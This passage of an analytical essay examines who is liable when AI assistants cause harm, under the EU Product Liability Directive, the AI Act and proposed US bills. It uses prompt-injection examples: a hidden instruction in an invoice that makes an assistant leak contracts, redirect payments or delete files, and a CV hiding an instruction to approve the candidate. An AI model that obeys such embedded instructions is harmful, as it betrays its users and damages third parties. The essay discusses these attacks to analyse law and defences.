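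A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect". Courts must consider any reasonably foreseeable use of the product and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. The directive sets no acceptable failure rate, so a court would have to decide whether users can expect an assistant to withstand an attack that works once in a thousand attempts, and whether the answer changes if a competitor's assistant fails half as often. A product isn't defective just because a better one exists, but competitors' results could influence what people are entitled to expect.

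Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market, but not if the cause is software under their control or a missing security update. This exception matters for services such as Copilot, which Microsoft runs and updates itself. When a new ability creates a new route for stealing data, as happened between EchoLeak and ReLeak, Microsoft could not avoid liability just by showing that the original product lacked the flaw.

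Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence fits prompt injection poorly because the weakness is well known. David C's view that it may never be fully cured does not help the provider, because the defence does not cover a known defect, even one that cannot be fixed. A provider might do better by arguing that a particular technique was new, although EU countries can remove this defence for some products.

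The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. That would be difficult when the provider holds the records, so courts can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if it does not. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The provider can then try to rebut the presumption.

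Under the directive, a manufacturer owes the injured person full compensation even if the damage was caused by a third party's act together with the product's defect. The directive's introductory notes give the example of an outsider who exploits a security flaw. The manufacturer can try to recover the money from the attacker, but it bears the loss if the attacker cannot be found.

Under the directive, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. This is the directive's closest equivalent to OpenAI's argument in the Raine case. A provider could cite a breach of its terms as evidence of fault, but the court would still have to decide whether the person's conduct was blameworthy, given their age and circumstances.

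A contract cannot limit or exclude the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so a cap such as OpenAI's would have no effect on a claim under the directive. A provider and a business customer can still agree who will ultimately pay.

### The supplier's invoice under the directive

The directive's rules on third parties and contract terms seem well suited to the case of the invoice that contained a hidden instruction. The attacker's involvement would not reduce the provider's liability, and an employee who missed invisible text would hardly be at fault. But the employer would recover nothing, because the directive compensates only natural persons (human beings), and only for listed kinds of damage.

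| What the hidden instruction does | Who suffers the loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends out other suppliers' contracts | The employer and the other suppliers | No, because companies can't claim and copying does not destroy or corrupt data |
| Redirects a payment | The employer | No, because the claimant is a company and has lost only money |
| Changes figures in a financial report | The employer | No, because the data are professional |
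| Deletes family photographs after a private user uploads a doctored bill | The private user | Yes, if the assistant was defective and caused the loss |
| Sends those photographs to a stranger | The private user | Usually no, unless the leak causes a medically recognised psychological injury |

A self-employed person is a natural person but may be no more able to claim compensation than the employer. The directive excludes physical property only if its owner uses it exclusively for work, so a laptop used for both work and family life could qualify. It has no such allowance for mixed-use data, so a freelancer whose AI assistant deletes a client list would probably have no claim, even if the list also held friends' addresses.

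The directive leaves other legal routes open. People whose personal details appeared in the stolen contracts might have a claim under data-protection law. The employer could sue the provider under their contract or under national negligence law, but the limits in the provider's business terms may well apply to those claims. The employer, as the party most likely to receive a poisoned invoice, therefore still depends heavily on the terms it negotiated.

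### The AI Act's duty of resilience

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires prevention before anyone suffers a loss. Under Article 15, high-risk AI systems must achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must be resilient against attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change the systems' behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as manipulated inputs and poisoned training data.

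A recruiter's system for screening CVs is normally high-risk, so Article 15 would cover an attack in which a candidate hides an instruction to approve the application. As with the nudification ban, a clause prohibiting this in the system's terms would not be enough. An assistant that checks invoices is usually not high-risk, even though it can be attacked in much the same way.

Article 15 requires a system's security measures to suit the circumstances and the risks, but they do not have to stop every attack. This leaves regulators to decide how much resilience is enough. A design such as CaMeL would give a provider something more definite to show them than a promise that the model usually ignores hostile text.

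The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

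The delay may also make compensation harder to get. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts presume that a product is defective if it fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Claimants cannot rely on this presumption for breaches of Article 15 until that article applies.

The two laws also overlap only partly. If a better candidate loses an interview because of a doctored CV, the provider may have breached Article 15, but the directive does not cover the candidate's economic loss. Both laws could apply if a hijacked medical device injured a patient, but the AI Act's duty for such devices takes effect last.

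### American proposals on harm to third parties

Several American proposals would make it easier for people outside the contract to sue. One is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House of Representatives. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. They call this liability regime "ambitious" but criticise the timetable, because most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

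In the invoice case, the other suppliers would be third parties. They could argue that the model acted against them when it sent their contracts to an outsider. A court would then have to decide whose intentions count, because the attacker wanted the contracts sent but the developer and the employee did not. The rule might help someone whose picture a Grok user had altered less, since the model produced what its user requested.

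The draft's sponsors have emphasised other powers. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, and says that Americans' safety should never depend on "a company's promise". The proposal would let states adopt stronger protections.

Another Democrat, Lori Trahan, has drafted a separate bill, the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would clarify developers' liability for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue. A Senate bill, posted on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website, classes AI systems as "covered products" in liability lawsuits, which could settle the argument over whether a chatbot is a product.

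A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, goes further. It would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, so an injured person would not have to prove carelessness. It would also bar liability waivers and forced arbitration, and void contracts that make others indemnify such a developer. The last rule could defeat the indemnity clause that xAI is using against its user. The institute's companion model bill on product liability (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would also void business contracts that pass a developer's liability to somebody else. The European directive generally does not void such contracts.

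### Better safeguards or narrower products?

Supporters of liability argue that it gives companies a reason to prevent harm whose cost would otherwise fall on others. Suppose hidden instructions cost an assistant's customers $40 million a year, and a $10 million safeguard would prevent three quarters of that loss. A provider that bears none of the loss may not buy the safeguard, especially if customers can't compare products' security. If the provider bears all the loss, spending $10 million saves it $30 million.

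Opponents are right that this would raise prices. The provider would still owe $10 million for the remaining harm, so its total cost would be $20 million a year, or $20 for each of a million customers. But those customers had been losing an average of $40 each, with the losses falling on whichever customers happened to be harmed. In this example, liability leaves customers better off overall.

Strict liability works less well if the provider can't charge for the product's full value. Suppose the assistant is free and earns the provider only $5 million a year, while its users value it at $50 million. Facing a $20 million bill, the provider would withdraw it, even though the benefit to users exceeds the full cost by $30 million. The Institute for Law & AI regards the effect on innovation as the strongest argument against strict liability, but replies that strict liability only makes developers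 pay for harm they cause. That reply is persuasive for a paid product whose price can rise, but weaker for free products and for benefits that spread to people who pay nothing.

A narrower product can also be safer. If a provider stops an invoice checker from sending email because it fears a lawsuit, customers lose little and gain protection against an entire kind of theft. Other restrictions mainly protect the provider. A chatbot that ends every conversation about emotional distress might reduce its provider's legal risk but leave some people without help.

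The legal standard affects which safeguards a company builds. The Future of Life Institute's product-liability bill would have courts consider human control mechanisms, security protocols and pre-release testing. These factors guide developers, but may also encourage them to collect evidence of compliance. The Institute for Law & AI wants companies to ask how to make their systems safe, not merely "what boxes they have to check". The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, sees liability as a backstop that gives other duties consequences, but thinks it will be hard to turn into a workable standard. Proposed federal rules depend on some evaluation methods that do not exist yet.

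Strict liability avoids much of the argument over whether a developer was careful enough, although claimants still have to trace the harm to the model. It has less effect on a company that could not pay for the damage. A developer with $1 billion in assets and no insurance cannot lose more than $1 billion, even if its model causes $50 billion in damage.

The gaps in the European directive weaken prevention as well as compensation. If 90% of the $40 million in harm fell on businesses, the provider would owe at most $4 million under the directive. The $10 million safeguard would save the provider only $3 million of that, so the directive alone would not justify the expense. Business customers would have to demand the safeguard in their contracts.

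There is little direct evidence about how AI companies respond to liability. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT about a month after the Raines sued, which is consistent with lawsuits leading to better safeguards. But the company was also facing intense press coverage and questions from regulators, so it might have introduced them without the lawsuit.
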